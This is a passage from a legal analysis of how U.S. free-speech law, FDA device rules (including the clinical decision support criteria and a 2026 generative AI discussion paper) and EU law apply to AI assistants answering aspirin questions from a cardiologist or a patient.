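These speakers were all human, so it was clear whose speech the advice was. A model has no constitutional rights, but the company that built it does, and it could argue that its choices about training and instructions make the output its expression, much as an editor's choices do. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI output because of the rights of a model's creators and users. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody is communicating when a model generates text. The company does not know what any particular reply will be, and often could not have predicted it.

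The best-known ruling on this question came from a Florida case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and others. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' replies were protected speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not over the ideas in the conversations.

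Conway left open whether AI output can be speech, and the company was free to raise the issue again with more evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Conway also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. This right may be more useful to AI companies than any right to speak, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model expresses ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had rights. In 1976, the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices in a case that consumers brought against Virginia's pharmacy board. A person who wants a summary of the aspirin trials has at least as strong an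 interest in receiving it as the people in those cases had in receiving propaganda or drug prices.

The listener's interest in personal advice is more contested. Jackson argued in *Chiles* that patients cannot sort through medical disagreements, so they benefit only from advice that meets the standard of care. That reasoning may apply even more strongly to someone alone with a chatbot. The majority placed more trust in listeners and stressed that Chiles's clients had consented to the conversations. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls the ruling "a direct warning" to states that want to dictate how AI systems communicate. The group has an interest in that reading, though, and *Chiles* was about a human counselor.

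### The five requests under the First Amendment

Request 1 has the strongest protection. A summary of the aspirin trials resembles Lowe's newsletter or a textbook, and users have a well-established right to receive such information. A law requiring a license to publish such a summary would almost certainly be unconstitutional, even if a court decided that the model itself is not a speaker. Request 2 has the same protection.

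In request 3, the assistant learns the user's circumstances, which satisfies part of White's test. The rest depends on whether it then recommends a choice for this user, which would be closer to exercising judgment on the user's behalf.

Courts would probably disagree most about request 4. Under White's test, a state could require a license for an answer that tells the user to stop taking aspirin. Under *Hines* and the broad reading of *Chiles*, the answer is speech, and the state would have to show that its law prevents real harm without restricting too much speech. The state would have a stronger case if it sued after an injury than if it punished a single harmless reply. Licensing statutes usually require no proof of injury. Colorado's law didn't either, and Gorsuch gave that as one reason it differed from malpractice law.

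The two parts of request 5 lead to different results. A written plan for stopping a drug still consists of words, so it raises the same dispute as request 4, although the state has a greater interest in safety. Changing a prescription is an act, even if the software does it by messaging a pharmacy, and free speech law would probably not protect it.

A ban on answering the first four requests would be harder to justify if a cardiologist made them about a patient, because the state already licenses the cardiologist, who would judge the answers.

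## FDA's four-part test for software that advises clinicians

Federal device law also restricts software less when it answers the cardiologist than when it answers the patient. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and makers need FDA clearance or approval before selling many devices. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The most important exemption for AI assistants, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives information or recommendations to help with a decision about a patient's care.

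FDA calls software that meets all four criteria Non-Device CDS. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who advises the industry, explained the reasoning in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. He said that if physicians can see the information behind a recommendation and double-check it, the software is only supporting their work.

The test applies to each function of a product separately. Under the U.S. Code, FDA may not regulate an exempt function as a device just because another function of the same product is a device. Functions are easy to tell apart when each has its own button, but an AI assistant may handle all five requests in one text box.

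In September 2022, after two drafts, FDA published guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 to delete some leftover wording about urgent decisions. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, and a software maker can take a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

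### Criterion 1: no images or signals

The maker must not intend the software to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.

FDA applies this criterion to raw data, not to reports about the data. Software can use a report in which a clinician has noted atrial fibrillation. It fails the criterion if it looks for atrial fibrillation itself by analyzing the intervals between heartbeats on a portable monitor, even if it uses only five intervals.

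How often someone takes a measurement also matters. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't form a pattern, so the years of blood pressure readings that OpenEvidence can show beside its answers are probably acceptable. Repeated blood tests over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack are not acceptable.

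Software that only searches and summarizes published studies passes easily. A product risks failing when a cardiologist uploads an electrocardiogram and asks what it shows. Many language models accept images, so a maker that wants the exemption may have to block such uploads or treat the function that interprets them as a device.

### Criterion 2: medical information from accepted sources

The software must be for "displaying, analyzing, or printing medical information about a patient or other medical information". The statute gives peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines as examples of "other medical information", which helps literature tools. FDA also accepts textbooks, approved drug labels and government recommendations. Information about a patient includes symptoms, demographic details, discharge summaries and certain test results.

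Software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers passes the test. A tool that predicts heart risk fails if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

Other sources must be "independently verified and validated" in a similar way and must not omit material information. The same wording appeared in the 2022 guidance, and *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption* (Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), written by lawyers who advise device makers, pointed out that it could exclude a company's white paper that no outsider had reviewed. It may also exclude preprints and conference abstracts. The law firm Covington notes that FDA has not explained how it will treat tools that rely on emerging evidence, which is often what doctors want from a literature search.

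A general-purpose model that answers from memory is less clearly within the criterion than one that searches PubMed, because nobody can tell which of its training texts an answer came from. The criterion concerns the information that goes into the software, so the published report of AQUATIC is an acceptable source even if the assistant fails to mention that the trial stopped early. That omission matters more under Criterion 4, because it makes the recommendation harder to judge.

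### Criterion 3: recommendations to a professional

The software must be for "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional" about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA defines a health care professional (HCP) as anyone licensed, registered or certified to give health care, which includes nurses and pharmacists. An assistant that advises patients cannot use this exemption, however good its sources are.

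FDA separates software that informs a professional's judgment from software that replaces or directs it. Listing options counts as informing, even if the software ranks them. For example, software can take a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a patient's record and give the doctor a ranked list of treatments. Drug-interaction warnings also count as informing, so an assistant could warn a cardiologist that taking aspirin with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding.

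Software fails the test if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a treatment plan for a specific patient. But a ranked list that begins with "stop the aspirin" may influence a busy doctor almost as much as that advice alone.

### Criterion 4: a basis the professional can review

Under the last criterion, the maker must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and must not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software when deciding about an individual patient. FDA recommends that the maker disclose:

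- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation studies
- facts about the particular patient that affect the recommendation, including anything missing from the record

Two of FDA's examples, both especially useful for literature tools, describe software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The software for cancer drugs passes the test. It shows the doctor how it chose the studies, identifies their full reports, and summarizes each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomized. It also explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient,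 and gives the warnings from the drugs' labels.

The software for depression treatments fails FDA's test. It discloses its purpose and the patient information it used, but it does not make the full study reports available, identify the best-matching studies or provide the label warnings.

An assistant that followed the cancer example would link to AQUATIC and also show the cardiologist how many patients the trial randomized, how old their stents were and whether this patient resembles them. If the only link led to a paywalled paper, FDA might not consider the full report available.

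Software trained on a large dataset can still fail the test if its maker discloses too little. In another example, the maker trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails because the doctor cannot tell which patient information it used, whether the maker tested it on separate data, or which factors mattered most to the result.

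### Whether a model that cites its sources can pass

Whether a clinician can review "the basis" of a recommendation depends on whether that means the published evidence or the process inside the model that produced it. A cardiologist can read the cited trials and decide whether they support the recommendation, but nobody can fully review the model's process.

FDA's guidance fits the first meaning better. FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, which may include AI techniques, but does not ask makers to expose a model's internal workings. An assistant could probably pass if it linked its claims to accessible studies, explained how it searched, reported its test results and pointed out missing facts about the patient. Citations alone would cover only part of this. Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria, so even a careful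 maker cannot be certain that its product would pass.

The choice of studies may be harder to review than the summaries of them. If an assistant cited only the trials in which more patients died on aspirin, a cardiologist could check every citation, find no mistakes and still have an incomplete picture. The account of how the software chose its studies is therefore important in the cancer example.

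Test results are also hard to present for a tool that answers almost any question, and they may become outdated when the underlying model changes. In an August 2026 discussion paper on AI devices, FDA asked how makers can detect and respond to updates to models they get from other companies.

Some critics doubt that independent review is realistic. Provider groups told FDA in October that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument was about devices, but it raises the question of whether doctors can review exempt software themselves. If hospitals cannot evaluate these tools, it seems optimistic to expect each doctor to do so between appointments.

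One reply is that checking a single recommendation against two or three trials is much easier than evaluating a whole product. Another is that the statutory test depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, not on how often doctors check. The second reply is a good legal answer, but it does little to protect patients whose doctors never open the links.

Congress allows FDA to bring a type of exempt software back under device regulation if the agency finds that its use is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. FDA must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment.

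### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation was a device. Covington points out that this seemed to require a list of options even when only one made medical sense. FDA also treated a score for a patient's risk of a disease as a specific output that failed Criterion 3.

The 2026 guidance still says that a specific output fails the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now applies enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such software as non-device CDS, but the guidance supports a narrower reading. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the software still fails the criterion and that this approach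 lets FDA withdraw its discretion later.

FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. A doctor who has to act immediately has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. The change made little practical difference, because software for urgent decisions is still a device.

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, pair software that qualifies for enforcement discretion with similar software that does not:

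| Qualifies if only one option is clinically appropriate | Remains under FDA oversight | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
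| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a professional reviews and finalizes | Also analyzes brain scans | 1 |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | 4 |

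The examples leave a large gap between predictions for the next 24 hours, which FDA still oversees, and predictions for the next 90 days, which can qualify. FDA has not said how soon a predicted event must be to make a decision time-critical, or how a maker should show that only one option is clinically appropriate.

FDA also asks for less detailed disclosures in the new guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger called the 2022 recommendations "virtually impossible to meet". FDA now wants makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader, which suits a doctor who needs to understand a drug recommendation quickly.

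### Whether FDA reads the statute too narrowly

Scott Gottlieb, who led FDA from 2017 to 2019, believes the agency departed from what Congress intended. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) warned that under the 2022 guidance, almost any AI tool built into an electronic health record might count as a device because it combined information from several sources, and that software companies might then leave out useful features. He would allow tools onto the market if they informed clinicians without making the diagnosis or treatment decision themselves and met FDA's standards for design and validation. The agency would check afterwards whether the tools improved decisions.

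The current guidance, revised in 2026 after Gottlieb wrote, answers part of this. Several of its examples of software that passes the test combine a patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details from the health record, so combining information does not by itself make software a device. But the deeper disagreement remains over how much freedom the statute gives to software that doctors may readily trust.

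King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the wording of Criterion 3 requires only that software support a professional or provide recommendations, so FDA had no basis for excluding risk scores, single options or urgent decisions. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, Thompson made the same objection to the limit on urgent decisions. These industry lawyers have clients that would benefit from a broader exemption, but their reading of Criterion 3 is persuasive, because software that offers only one option is still providing a recommendation.

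FDA strengthened the legal basis for its limit on urgent decisions by moving it to Criterion 4. Its main worry under this criterion is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not mention it. The statute says that the professional should not rely primarily on the software, so FDA can reasonably ask whether the user has time to think.

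Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern with only one source, a 2004 aeronautics paper. That is weak support for a rule about medicine, although newer experiments have found the same tendency in doctors who use AI. If a software maker challenged FDA in court, the judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

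Other lawyers worry that FDA is now too lenient. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and suggested diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them.

FDA has not yet decided how the test applies to generative AI. Its August discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify which functions are devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency not to call software a device if it falls outside the statutory definition. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states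 that the paper does not change policy, so the 2016 criteria and the January guidance still apply.

### The cardiologist's five requests

If the cardiologist types in the patient's details and the assistant uses published studies and guidelines, all five requests should meet Criteria 1 and 2. A request would no longer meet both if it included an image or a heart tracing for the assistant to interpret.

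Request 1, for a summary of the aspirin trials, should also pass the other two criteria, because the summary gives reference information to a professional and cites the trials it is based on. It may not need the exemption, since a general summary is much like a textbook chapter, and FDA does not regulate textbooks as devices. Request 2 should also pass if the assistant makes clear how little evidence there is about people over 75 with old stents.

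Request 3 is for the evidence on people like the cardiologist's 78-year-old patient. This is very close to matching a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers, which FDA gives as an example that passes. To meet Criterion 4, the assistant should identify the trials that fit best and say which facts are missing, such as whether a stent has ever clotted.

The assistant's answer to request 4 can pass if it sets out the reasons for stopping and continuing aspirin and ranks the options. A reply of only "stop the aspirin" fails Criterion 3, but FDA would not enforce the rules if stopping were the only clinically appropriate option and the assistant showed the basis for its answer. Stopping may be the only appropriate option for a patient like those in AQUATIC, but that is less likely for someone with a recent stent, so the assistant would have to make a medical judgment to know whether a one-line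 answer was acceptable. If the patient were bleeding heavily in an emergency room, the decision would be time-critical and the answer would also fail Criterion 4.

A plan for stopping the drug, the first half of request 5, fails Criterion 3 because it is a treatment plan for a specific patient. Like the plan for cognitive impairment, it could still qualify for enforcement discretion if it is the only appropriate course and the cardiologist reviews and finalizes it. Software that changed the prescription without waiting for the cardiologist would fail Criteria 3 and 4, because it would replace the cardiologist's judgment and leave no chance to review the decision first.

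## When FDA treats software for patients as a medical device

The exemption for decision support software does not apply when the software advises a patient, rather than a cardiologist, on whether the patient should stop taking aspirin. In its January 2026 guidance, FDA states that software functions that "support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers" meet the definition of a device.

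Read alone, that sentence would cover any chatbot that advises a user about a drug. Yet hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and FDA has not reviewed it for that use. Companies can sell general chatbots without this review partly because of how the law defines a device and partly because FDA has chosen not to pursue them.

### Why general chatbots are on the market without review

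Software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and FDA's sentence about patients doesn't change that. Software without such a purpose doesn't need an exemption, so OpenAI's disclaimer that Health is not for diagnosis or treatment matters legally.

FDA gives wellness products further leeway. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that FDA does not typically regulate AI that offers general wellness information. The agency relaxed its approach again in January 2026. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that wearable devices could provide information without FDA regulation unless their makers claimed the information was "medical grade".

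Some companies had already relied on a similar distinction. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that analyzes users' data and makes personalized wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reported that the company saw no need to submit the feature to FDA. OpenAI's suggestion of a brisk walk after dinner is the same kind of advice. Advice to stop taking aspirin is harder to call wellness advice, because someone with coronary disease takes aspirin as a treatment.

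FDA can also use enforcement discretion for software that is legally a device. In the guidance, the agency says it supports wider access to decision support for patients and will follow its existing policies on mobile apps and wellness products. Some of those policies list functions that FDA does not intend to regulate actively. The agency promises to add examples as software for patients develops.

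Makary was more direct on Fox Business. He said FDA was "not going to outrun that lion" when a product such as ChatGPT or Google was "simply providing information", and that it would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result. He still wanted the agency to guard against "major safety concerns".

Those remarks fit request 1 well but request 4 poorly, because "stop taking the aspirin" is more than information. In the same interview, Makary said he did not want people changing their medicines because of a rough estimate from a screening tool. He was talking about wearables, but the concern applies at least as much to a chatbot that directly recommends such a change. His remarks do not bind FDA. By August, Kyle Diamantas was leading the agency as acting commissioner, and a new leader can set different priorities without a change in the law.

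### Is ChatGPT Health a device despite its disclaimer?

A company's own description of its product is only one kind of evidence about intended use. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, make the case against OpenAI in the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. They explain that FDA can infer intent from any relevant source, including a product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and what the company knows about how customers use it.

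ChatGPT Health is designed to read users' medical records and tailor its replies to them. OpenAI has also acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile assume that many will use it to avoid paying to see a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish. They argue that if OpenAI knows this and does not build in limits to prevent it, leaving out those limits is a design choice that shows the company intends the product to diagnose. They conclude that FDA should be obliged to act.

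OpenAI can reasonably answer that it advertises help with understanding test results, preparing for appointments and choosing a diet, none of which requires giving the patient a diagnosis. If a maker intended every use that it foresaw and failed to block, a search engine would also be a medical device, because its owner knows that people type in their symptoms. Martin and Peile need a further reason to distinguish ChatGPT Health from Google.

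The product's replies could be evidence of what it is for. A search engine returns pages that other people wrote for everyone, but an assistant with access to someone's records writes a new answer for that person. If it regularly answers request 4 with a recommendation, and its maker knows this and leaves it that way, the disclaimer describes the product inaccurately. Scott Winters alleges that an earlier version of ChatGPT offered, without his asking, to help with a treatment plan for his symptoms. An offer like that is better evidence of what a product is for than a user's persistent attempts to get a diagnosis from it.

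Lawyers who advise companies seem to take this possibility seriously. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) recommends that companies consider realistic outputs and user interactions, not only their own claims, when judging whether a function is a device.

Martin and Peile also suggest that one diagnostic function could bring the whole product under FDA's authority. That probably goes too far, because device law treats each function separately. The device rules could cover the function that recommends a drug without covering the one that explains a cholesterol result. OpenAI's redesign in July made the two harder to separate, since any conversation can now draw on a user's records.

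The argument that some of ChatGPT's functions are devices is therefore fairly strong, and the argument that all of Health is a device is weaker. Neither argument has much practical effect unless FDA decides to act, because courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law.

### An insulin app that keeps the model away from the dose

One company, UpDoc, instead asked FDA to clear its diabetes app. In late June 2026, it announced that the agency had done so the previous December. The law firm Steptoe reports that UpDoc describes the app as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

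The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and only a clinician can prescribe it. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting doses. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by speaking or typing. Software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings, and the app gives the patient the instruction.

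According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm handles the dosing, so the model does not choose the drug, set the dose or decide when to change it. The model also does not interpret symptoms. The company states in its summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, that the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom the clinician's plan does not cover.

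UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case d-Nav, another insulin dose calculator. FDA listed clinical studies as "not applicable" and relied on software tests and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes, such as adding languages or newly approved insulins, without a new submission. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

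Sources differ on whether this was FDA's first clearance of a patient-facing language model. After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. FDA's decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. The most likely explanation is that FDA sees the product as a dose calculator with a conversational way to enter data, while UpDoc emphasizes the conversation.

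With a similar app for aspirin, the cardiologist would decide whether and when the patient should stop taking it. The chatbot could remind the patient of the date, ask about bleeding and refer anything unexpected to the clinic. That would be useful, but the chatbot would not be answering request 4, because the cardiologist would already have answered it. Steptoe expects later products to gradually give the model more of the decision.

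### Why FDA's advisers worried about therapy chatbots

Unlike UpDoc, a therapy chatbot cannot separate the conversation from the treatment, because the conversation is the treatment. On November 6, 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about such products. FDA (2025) introduced its questions by citing a mental health crisis and a shortage of providers, and suggested that new devices might help.

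Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, describes the hypothetical case of a patient with major depressive disorder who does not want to see a therapist but is willing to try a prescription device that uses a language model to imitate one. FDA then asked about selling the device over the counter, letting it diagnose depression as well as treat it, and offering it to children and adolescents.

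Panel members saw some value in the prescription version, especially where patients have no therapist nearby. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai agreed that something was better than nothing, "but only if the benefits outweigh the risks". Several members wanted a clinician to review conversations and step in when necessary. John Torous, a psychiatrist, asked what researchers should compare such a chatbot with, since it might look effective compared with no treatment but much less effective compared with medication or a daily walk.

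The over-the-counter version worried members more. They called for randomized trials run by someone other than the developer, and Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist, doubted that software could diagnose depression reliably when experienced clinicians find it difficult. Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America thought the product sounded more like a wellness app, and said FDA would first have to define therapy.

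Jackson's comment shows an awkward result of the intended-use rule. A company that says its chatbot treats depression might need years of trials, while a company that sells a general chatbot without making such a claim needs none, even if its users talk to it about the same symptoms. The rule therefore gives companies a reason not to mention medical uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, said most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency explained what it would require.

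FDA has tried to work more closely with some of these companies through its TEMPO pilot, which exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI agent.

### The two axes in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI in medical devices. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and FDA states that it sets no expectations for future applications and does not consider whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. It still gives the clearest picture so far of how FDA might assess an assistant that talks to patients.

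FDA proposes to judge the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

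Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency room, or telling someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

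In this scheme, the difference between information and direction is one of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This may be the paper's most important idea for a company that relies on disclaimers, although it concerns how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device.

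FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the exemption for clinicians' software, which depends on whether the user can review the basis of a recommendation. The agency would also consider how a long conversation can drift from general information into instructions. It would count errors in both directions, since an assistant that sent everyone to the emergency room would cause needless care and anxiety, and people might stop trusting it.

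### How FDA might test these products

People can ask a conversational product an almost unlimited range of questions, so nobody can test every one. FDA's approach borrows from how doctors are assessed. They take exams, work under supervision and then face periodic checks.

The exam would be benchmarking, in which the maker runs the finished product through large sets of test cases. A good score for the underlying model would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten things FDA might test, and many of them suit the aspirin question. The product should:

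- recognize an emergency, such as heavy bleeding
- stay within its intended scope when a user pushes it or a conversation runs long
- admit uncertainty when evidence is contested or out of date
- know about interactions between drugs, and ask for missing facts before it reaches a conclusion
- give consistent answers when users word the same question differently

The people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. FDA would expect the same independence if another language model did the grading.

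Clinical confirmation would then show whether the product works with real users. The least demanding option is to run it on past patients' questions. A maker could also run it alongside normal care without showing anyone the output, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which FDA would not require for every product. When a question has no single right answer, FDA might compare the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Those two standards could give quite different results for aspirin, since many doctors kept patients on both drugs for years.

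After a product goes on sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of conversations and watch for declining performance. FDA asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before approval. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors this trade, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a product while monitoring catches problems nobody predicted. Monitoring does catch such problems, but only after patients have received the bad answers. Lenz adds that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

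Lenz also thinks the agency skipped an earlier step. A maker has to specify what its product should do before anyone can say whether the product passed, and FDA does not explain how to write such a specification for software whose outputs vary.

### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, providers and device companies.

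The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to plan testing but does not want them to become a new device classification system. It fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design products to fit the boundaries instead of addressing the risks, and it asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples. It also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. In its view, a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

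The Chamber is right about that difference, but the example depends on the patient waiting for the appointment. Someone who reads that patients like them did better without aspirin may stop taking it that evening.

Others want FDA to oversee more than the products that already count as devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper would not by itself extend oversight that far, because the grid applies only to functions that meet the definition of a device.

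FDA intends to use the responses to develop guidance. Covington warns that this could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

### The patient's five requests on the grid

FDA has not classified the aspirin question, but its other examples suggest roughly how it would classify each request from a patient.

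| Request | How independently the software acts | Likely to be a device function? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What do the trials show? | Gives non-directive information | Probably not |
| 2. What do they show for people over 75 with an old stent? | Gives non-directive information | Probably not |
| 3. What does the evidence say about people like me? | Between informing and directing, depending on the reply | Unclear |
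| 4. Should I stop taking aspirin? | Directs action, if it answers yes or no | Probably, if intended use includes such advice |
| 5. Give me a plan for stopping | Directs action in more detail | Very likely |
| 5. Change my prescription | Takes action, with or without a clinician's supervision | Almost certainly |

The requests differ much less on the other axis. All five concern the same decision, so a wrong answer to any of them could lead to the same harm. A patient who wrongly keeps taking aspirin may have a major bleed, and one with a recent stent who wrongly stops may have a heart attack. A wrong summary of the trials could contribute to either result if the patient acted on it. The main reason to treat request 1 as safer is that the patient still has to work out what the summary means for them, and may ask a doctor first.

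Among FDA's examples, the closest to request 4 is advice on adjusting insulin, which the agency places high on the grid. Request 3 could end up close to that example because a sentence like "Patients with your history had fewer deaths without aspirin" is specific and personal and points to one action, even though it contains no recommendation.

A patient may also make all of these requests in one conversation. If FDA judged an assistant by where its conversations realistically lead, the maker could not rely on the first answer being harmless. The maker would have to show that the assistant does not give advice when the patient later asks for it, or accept that the function giving that advice is a device.

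## Where European and British law draw the line

OpenAI left Europe out when it launched ChatGPT Health, although people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about medicines such as aspirin. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that people in the European Union and Britain would have to wait until the company had worked through additional compliance measures.

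European device law broadly resembles FDA's, but it has no exemption for software that advises clinicians. European countries also differ on who may give medical advice. Germany restricts the activity itself, as American states do under the conduct rule, while Britain mostly restricts who may use doctors' titles.

### How the EU decides whether software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The evidence of intent is mainly what the maker states in labels, instructions and sales material. How the software works hardly matters, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). FDA can consider other evidence, so it would be harder in Europe to argue that OpenAI shows an intent to diagnose by failing to block diagnosis.

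The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which the group revised in June 2025, turns the definition into a series of questions. The group represents the EU's member states, and its guidance is not binding. Three of the questions matter most for an AI health assistant:

1. Does the software do more with data than store, archive or transmit it, or run a simple search?
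2. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
3. Does the maker intend it for a medical purpose?

If any answer is no, the software is generally not a device in its own right. A simple search matches records to the user's search terms, as a library catalog does. A search that interprets what it finds, for example by picking out medical findings in a health record, does not count as simple.

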